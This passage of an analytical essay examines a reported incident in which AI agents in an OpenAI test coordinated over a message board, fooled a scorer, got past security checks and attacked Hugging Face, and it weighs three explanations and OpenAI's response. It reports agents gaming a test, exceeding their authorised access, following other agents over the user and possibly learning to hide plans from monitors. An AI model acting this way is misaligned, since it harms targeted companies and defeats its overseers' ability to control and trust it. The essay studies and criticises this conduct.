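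But "more than halfway" combines what the agents could do with what they wanted. Together, they could do far more than one agent editing a test, but there is much less evidence that their aims had changed as much. Agents planning to take over a company would need to hide the plan from people, whereas these agents mainly tried to fool a scorer and get past automated security checks. Some volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs, which is nearly the opposite of the drive to survive that Omohundro predicted. Cotra could reply that worker bees also die for the hive, and that a group can be hard to stop even if its members don't mind stopping.

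Another interpretation is that the agents were only trying very hard to finish a task. OpenAI leans towards this view in its technical report, which calls the models' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the actions as misaligned with the goals of those tasks. This interpretation explains well why the attack began and why so many agents asked about the scorer, but it explains less well why agents gave up their own chances in order to help others.

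It isn't very comforting either. A Risk player who breaks into a tournament organiser's office to find out how the judges settle ties doesn't want to conquer the world, but she has committed a burglary, and her friends would be right to worry about what else she might do to win.

A third reading is that much of the behaviour came from other agents' instructions and from training to work in teams. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and agents may have treated requests on the board as legitimate instructions. This would explain why newcomers joined so quickly and why one volunteer wrote, "We should obey collective." It doesn't explain the first steps, since nobody had told the founder to set up a board. Only 25 of the 100 sampled agents cited an assignment or a division of labour, although others may have followed the group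 without saying so.

The agents are also seriously at fault under the third reading. They knew what the user had authorised, and a request from another agent couldn't extend that authorisation. An agent that will attack a company because its peers are doing so may have no ambition of its own, but any ambitious agent that learns to give orders can use it.

I think the second reading best explains how the attack started, and the third best explains how it spread so fast. For Cotra's forecast to come true, agents would also have to go from fooling a scorer to fooling people. Developers could cause this by accident if they punished agents only when human reviewers caught them, because training would then reward the agents that the reviewers missed.

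### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and its improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

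On 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, OpenAI connected them with the attack and stopped the ExploitGym tests. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the internal model. OpenAI says the safeguards in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, and it plans to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely. Closer monitoring should help with agents that write out their plans as openly as these did, provided later models don't learn to leave such plans out of their reasoning.

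In late August, Axios reported that OpenAI was still delaying its next model, Astra. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September. At the end of that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.
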